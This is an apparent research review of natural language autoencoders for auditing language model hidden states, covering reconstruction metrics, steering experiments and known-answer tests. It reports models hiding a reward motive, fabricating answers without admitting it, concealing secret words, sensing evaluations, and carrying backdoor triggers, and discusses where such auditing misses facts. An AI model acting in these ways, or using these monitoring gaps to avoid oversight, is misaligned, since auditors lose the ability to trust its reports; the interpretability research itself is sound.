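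They suggest that the edit may fail because the plan has its main effect at a different layer, because it is spread over several tokens, or because the reconstructor rebuilt it imperfectly. In the last case, the leftover could still contain part of the plan to say "rabbit" and counteract the edit. A researcher could test this by also swapping in the leftover from a couplet whose planned rhyme is "mouse". If the success rate rises well above a half, the leftover contributed to the failures. If it doesn't, the plan probably depends on other layers or positions.

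### States that no real text produces

A state that combines parts of two runs may never occur on real text, and the model's response to it can be misleading. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use the second, and a negative value there favours "Italy", but it is 0 in both runs. The model therefore doesn't use this state to tell the cities apart.

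Now suppose a poor decoder reconstructs the Paris state (1, 0) as (0.5, −0.5), which leaves (0.5, 0.5). For Rome, all the signs are reversed. Combining the Paris reconstruction with the Rome leftover gives

(0.5, −0.5) + (−0.5, −0.5) = (0, −1)

The second coordinate is now −1, so the model favours "Italy". This effect comes from a value that neither run contained, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the leftover carried the city. Swapping the whole state is a way to detect this mistake, because replacing (1, 0) with (−1, 0) doesn't change the answer.

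It also helps to swap in a leftover from a different text about Paris. If that changes the answer too, mixing the runs has an effect of its own, which the researcher should subtract from the effect of the Rome leftover.

A swap can also miss information that the leftover carries. In the J-space study, the researchers replaced a country's input embedding with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings, using 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. In early layers, the state changed smoothly with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply when the weights crossed a threshold. When the mixture was evenly balanced, the states in later layers still mostly settled near one country, and which one depended on the sentence.

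Dehaene and colleagues asked for this kind of evidence in their first draft and accept that the new results show an all-or-none response. Such a response matters for leftover swaps because r_A + e_B is also a mixture. If the reconstruction strongly indicates Paris and the leftover weakly indicates Rome, the later layers may resolve the mixture to Paris, and the output will barely change.

The researcher can check for this by combining the Rome leftover with an average reconstruction that doesn't favour either city. If the model answers "Italy" with the average reconstruction but "France" with the Paris one, the leftover carries the city and the Paris reconstruction was overriding it. The average reconstruction may itself be unusual, so she should repeat the test with the Paris leftover, which should give "France".

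## When a small leftover hides the fact being sought

Auditors usually look for a particular fact, such as whether a model suspects that someone is testing it. A high FVE doesn't show that the decoder recovered that fact, because FVE averages over everything that varies in the hidden state.

Suppose the fact lies along one direction, which holds a share s of the variance. The total FVU is the average of the FVUs in all the perpendicular directions, weighted by their shares of the variance. None of these terms can be negative, so

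FVU along the fact's direction ≤ total FVU / s

If the decoder's total FVU is 0.2 and a direction holds half of the variance, the FVU in that direction is at most 0.4. If the direction holds only 1% of the variance, the limit is 20. A decoder that always outputs the average value has an FVU of 1 in that direction, so a limit of 20 doesn't guarantee that the decoder recovers any information about it.

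Rare facts account for especially little variance. Suppose the total variance is 1, and a fact shifts the state by a length of 0.3 in the 1% of states where it is present. The fact then contributes 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.09, or about 0.0009, to the variance. If a decoder misses the fact every time, its FVE falls by less than 0.001.

A researcher who knows which direction encodes the fact can measure the FVE along it separately. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that a person could learn the fact from an NLA's text. If a description mentions Seoul and Korean grammar, the reconstructor may move the state along a "Korean writer" direction, even though the description never mentions the writer.

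### Telling states apart

Denamganaï measured how well reconstruction separates right descriptions from wrong ones, using the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. He scored each description by the cosine between its reconstruction and the true hidden state. For each of 40 conversations, he compared the NLA's description of that conversation with its descriptions of eight others. The right description scored higher in all 320 comparisons.

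He then had another language model falsify one claim in each description and leave the rest alone. He kept only the 48% of edits in which a judge confirmed that the meaning had changed, and these covered 35 conversations. The original description beat the falsified one in 60.2% of comparisons (95% interval 47% to 73%), where guessing would give 50%.

The falsified descriptions could still usually be matched to the right conversation. When Denamganaï used them to pick the matching state out of all 40, the choice was correct 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the original descriptions.

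The angles help explain this. As mentioned earlier, changing one token moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees on average, while the reconstruction already missed the true state by 22 degrees. The small move was almost at right angles to the existing miss. For an exact right angle,

cos(new miss) = cos 22° × cos 1.6°

which gives a new miss of 22.06 degrees. Denamganaï measured the same average increase, 0.06 degrees, for descriptions with one false claim. Light rewording that kept every claim true increased the miss by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. The change from "trademark" to "copyright", for example, made one of a description's nine claims false, but a typical harmless paraphrase would have cost more.

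There may still be a weak response to meaning. When Denamganaï swapped single words mechanically, without making sure the claim became false, the original won only 48% to 51% of comparisons. Fluent false claims were slightly easier to reject than these swaps, though he had expected them to be harder. The intervals overlap, so the difference is only suggestive.

The 60.2% depends on an assumption that the NLA's original claims were true. If a claim was already false, replacing it with another falsehood leaves no true description to prefer, and even an ideal score would win only half of the time. Suppose a fifth of the edited claims had originally been true. An ideal score would then win

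0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%

of comparisons. The angles suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Even if all of the 0.06-degree increase came from a fifth of the cases, it would be only 0.3 degrees in each of them. Checking the original claims against the conversations would show how much the assumption matters.

Another scoring method might also do better than the cosine. Denamganaï trained a small probe on the reconstructor's output to tell original descriptions from reworded ones. The probe scored 0.90, compared with 0.53 for the cosine and 0.5 for chance. He hasn't yet tried it on falsified claims.

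Denamganaï's study covers one NLA, and an auditor could check all of the edited claims by reading the conversation. It doesn't test claims about what the model plans or intends. The perfect result in the 320 comparisons may also require only information from the conversation. Denamganaï cites Audrey Anurin's analysis, which concluded that released NLAs mostly summarise their input, and a rough summary is enough to tell one conversation from eight others.

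### Identification and description

Šekrst and Geld argue that this gap is built into the method because a description can identify a hidden state without explaining it.

They contrast reconstruction with an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a feature for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer might have stayed the same, which would have refuted the claim that the feature stood for Texas.

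The hidden state for Texas could be described as "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". Šekrst and Geld imagine a reconstructor that recovers only what the two descriptions have in common, so both get the same score, though they accept that a real one would produce different reconstructions. Only the first description helps explain how the model got from Dallas to Austin, and the score doesn't measure that difference.

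The deletion experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answers this argument, because deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that the score may reflect closeness in topic. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. In a passage about Korean history, for example, a false claim that the text names a particular royal chronicle still points towards the right topic.

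They also note that false claims should become rarer if training penalised them, but their rate stayed roughly flat. All the deleted claims were about the input text, not the model's reasoning. The deletion results therefore give some reason to trust true-sounding claims about the text on average, but they can't show whether a particular claim about what the model was thinking is true.

Steering gives stronger evidence. In the rhyming experiment described earlier, editing a description changed the rhyme. But the new text contained "mouse", so the steering might simply have made that word more likely.

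Another experiment avoids this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in NLA descriptions of the last token of the formula. The edit didn't include any odd numbers. They reconstructed states from the original and edited text, averaged the difference over five descriptions, and added it to the model's state at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

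Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited word changed the state in a way that affected the model's choice. But they point out that the model might respond to the added vector as it would to a prompt that penalises even numbers. In that case, the experiment doesn't show that the original state was a belief about reward. The setting is also fragile. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that small changes to the prompt altered the model's answers and that the behaviour did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

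The same disagreement arises over whether NLAs can detect that a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if the NLA's description of any token mentioned an evaluation. This happened in 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 sets of evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote about a test. Making prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, and steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test raised or lowered it as expected.

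These results show that some part of the state tracks the difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that a part that responds only to how artificial a prompt looks would behave the same way. A researcher could separate the two by writing artificial-looking prompts that clearly come from real users and checking whether the descriptions still mention a test.

They propose checking a clause in two steps. The researcher edits the clause and compares the reconstructions from before and after the edit. If they are the same, the reconstruction score doesn't support the clause, so the clause should count as unverified. If they differ, the researcher steers the model with the difference and checks whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts.

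This test is sensible, but a clause can fail it because the researcher intervened at the wrong layer. Replacing the state with the edited reconstruction didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently did in Haiku 3.5, using an NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

### False claims and vague ones

Auditors can't run a steering experiment for every sentence, so they need some idea of which claims to take seriously. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA against the input text. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about specific details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several of the last ten tokens were also more likely to be true. We don't know whether these patterns hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

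Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by training against them. A judge read the text and several possible continuations and scored each description for accuracy, and this score became part of the verbalizer's reward. Fifty extra steps at the end of training substantially improved accuracy, but the descriptions became less likely to mention concepts the researchers had injected into the state.

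Using this accuracy reward throughout training worked badly. One test passage described an event for students of Korean, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola. The NLA rewarded for accuracy throughout training described it as an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is less likely to be wrong but much less specific. A lower rate of false claims can therefore come with more missing facts, so researchers should measure both.

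### Tests with known answers

To measure how often descriptions miss a fact, a researcher needs cases in which she already knows the fact. Bazzani and Mossing built several for Qwen3-8B:

| Fact to find | How the researchers knew it | Score after the first 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Age group of a blog's author | Labels in the collection of blogs | Flat |
| Period of a book, from 1700 to 1920 | Date of the book | Fell |
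| Whether a hint caused a wrong answer | They removed the hint and asked again | Flat |
| Method behind a maths answer | A judge chose plausible methods | Fell |
| Secret word that a model conceals | Finetuning had put it there | Rose for most of training |
| Injected concept | They added it to the hidden state | Rose for most of training |

Reconstruction kept improving throughout, so in two of the six tests a smaller leftover came with a worse description of the fact.

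The blog and book tests, and a similar one on the native language of essay writers, cover facts that Qwen3-8B may pick up from a text but can't report well. The researchers asked it for each fact in 32 wordings, and with almost every wording it did better from the NLA descriptions alone than from the text. The descriptions evidently revealed information that Qwen3-8B didn't report when asked directly. A stronger model could find much of this information without an NLA, since Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

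The hint test gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. The hint had misled the model if it chose the marked answer but got the question right without the mark, but not if it gave the same wrong answer both times. A judge had to use the description of the hidden state at the last mark to tell which case had occurred. The prompt alone can't settle this, because which case occurred depends on what the model would have done without the mark.

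The maths test gives weaker evidence than the drop in the book test, where every book has a known date. Qwen3-8B had to answer immediately, and the judge looked for any plausible solution method in a description of the state just before the answer. Nobody knew which method the model had used, so a falling score could mean that the descriptions lost real information or that they contained fewer plausible guesses.

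Bazzani and Mossing also gave the model 62 clerical tasks that were impossible because required information was missing. They kept the cases in which it reliably invented an answer without admitting it. Some descriptions from these cases contained phrases such as "mock license records". On transcripts where the model had invented nothing, only about 1% of descriptions suggested that it had. The scores varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use them to compare NLAs.

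### Finding out why a fact is missing

Suppose an auditor reads descriptions of an essay by a Japanese speaker, and none mentions the writer's native language. She should first check that she has read enough of them. If 5% of descriptions would mention the language, there is a 36% chance that 20 independent samples would all omit it.

She should also try other tokens. Bazzani and Mossing found secret words far more often at the start of the model's reply than elsewhere. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared a finetuned model with its original, they found the most informative tokens before the user's prompt. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' transcripts, the model's output included a suspicion that it was being tested, but the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention it.

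If the fact is still missing, the auditor can consider the three explanations given by Bazzani and Mossing. They don't run a separate test for each one, but the auditor could design such tests.

Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the hidden state doesn't contain the fact in the hint and blog tests, where changes to the NLA helped no more than longer training did. They also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several methods of reading hidden states, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript for predicting how changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour.

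To test this, the auditor can train a probe for native language on many essays and score it on essays by new writers about new topics. A poor score wouldn't prove that the information is absent, so the auditor should also try more flexible probes and other layers and tokens.

A useful test case is one in which the state definitely contains the fact. Denamganaï suggests steering a model towards a persona while leaving the transcript unchanged, which gives two different states for the same text. Anyone who reads only the text must guess which state goes with it. If the verbalizer's descriptions distinguish the states, the difference must have come from the hidden state. A researcher should confirm separately that the steering changed the model's behaviour and that it didn't produce a state unlike those the verbalizer was trained on.

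**Training can reward other details more than the fact being sought.** Descriptions have a length limit, which was 150 tokens in Bazzani and Mossing's setup. Suppose that naming the writer's language and quoting the last few words of the text each take ten tokens, but naming the language lowers the FVU by 0.001 and quoting the text lowers it by 0.005. A well-trained verbalizer will quote the text and leave out the language. This could explain why the book scores fell as reconstruction improved.

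To test this, the auditor makes two versions of each description, one with an added sentence that correctly names the writer's language and one with a sentence that names the wrong language. Both are equally unusual for the reconstructor, so comparing them is fairer than comparing a longer description with the original. She should train a fresh reconstructor on these descriptions, because the old one may never have learned to use the added sentences. Then she measures how much the true sentence improves reconstruction on new essays. If it helps no more than the false one, or less than other text of the same length, training for reconstruction gives the verbalizer no incentive to include it.

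She needs a large sample because single claims have small effects. If the true sentence wins 60% of the time, she needs about 200 independent essays for an 80% chance of distinguishing that from guessing.

Another approach is to remove the competing content. As described earlier, Blasi Núñez and colleagues did this by describing only the difference between a finetuned model's state and the original's. Such descriptions are useful only if the verbalizer can handle vectors it never saw in training, so they tested it on analogies. They combined the states for three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and had the verbalizer describe the result. When they took each state at its word's own position, 80% to 87% of descriptions contained the expected fourth word, and almost none contained the subtracted word. If the missing fact appears in the description of a difference, the verbalizer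 can express it.

**The verbalizer hasn't learned to report the fact.** In this case, the true sentence improves reconstruction more than the text it would replace, but the verbalizer rarely writes it. More training should then raise the share of descriptions that mention the language. Secret words and injected concepts followed this pattern.

Learning can be slow because reinforcement learning strengthens only what the verbalizer already sometimes writes. Bazzani and Mossing's training produced 2,048 descriptions per step, or about a million over 500 steps. A sentence that appears once in 10,000 descriptions would appear about 100 times, often for essays where it is false. Adding correct examples to the warm start would test whether rarity is the obstacle.

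| Explanation | Probe on the hidden state | Adding the true sentence | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the state | Close to guessing | No better than a false one | No improvement |
| Not rewarded | Finds the fact | Helps less than the text it replaces | Mentions stay rare or decline |
| Not yet learned | Finds the fact | Helps more than the text it replaces | Mentions increase |

More than one explanation can apply. For instance, the state may hold only a weak trace of the fact, which a probe can find but which doesn't justify using ten tokens of text to describe it.

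### Information that may not fit into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also speculate that some information may be in a form that the model can't express in language at all. Their example is a model with a backdoor, meaning that someone has trained it to behave differently when a certain trigger appears in the input. Such a model might be unable to put the trigger into words, even though other interpretability methods can detect it. They say that this doesn't seem to have hindered their audits so far, but any facts the audits missed would not appear in their results.

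The conjecture can't be true of everything an NLA fails to mention. If a probe can detect a trigger, a researcher can put that information into words by labeling the probe's output "the trigger is present". The conjecture has to be about what a verbalizer can learn to express, or about patterns that people have no name for.

The backdoor example also combines two problems. The hidden state may well represent the trigger when it appears in the prompt. Otherwise, the state may contain nothing about the trigger, because that information is stored in the model's weights. If the verbalizer then fails to name the trigger, the simplest explanation is that the information isn't in the state.

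A correct answer can mislead too, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model and shares its knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models. Their NLA's descriptions sometimes named the study, although the NLA's own training texts didn't include those documents. This shows that an NLA can reveal hidden knowledge, but the name may have come from the verbalizer's weights. Denamganaï cites a study by Li and colleagues, which found that such tools often report their own knowledge instead of that of the model under study. Running the same verbalizer on states from a model that wasn't trained on the documents would help show where the name came from. If the verbalizer still names the study, it is supplying the name itself.

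A good test of the conjecture would require models with many known triggers. Researchers would first show that a probe detects each trigger in the hidden state and that the model uses what the probe detects. They would then train a verbalizer on labelled examples of some triggers and test it on others. As a control, they would do the same with ordinary facts that take up as much variance as the triggers and are as easy for a probe to find.

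Suppose the probe is right 99% of the time for both kinds of fact, and the verbalizer reports 90% of the ordinary facts but does no better than guessing on the triggers. Missing information, low reward and lack of practice would then be poor explanations for the failure, and the conjecture would be plausible for that kind of verbalizer. If a verbalizer with a different warm start then reported the triggers, the obstacle would have been the first verbalizer's training, not the form of the information.
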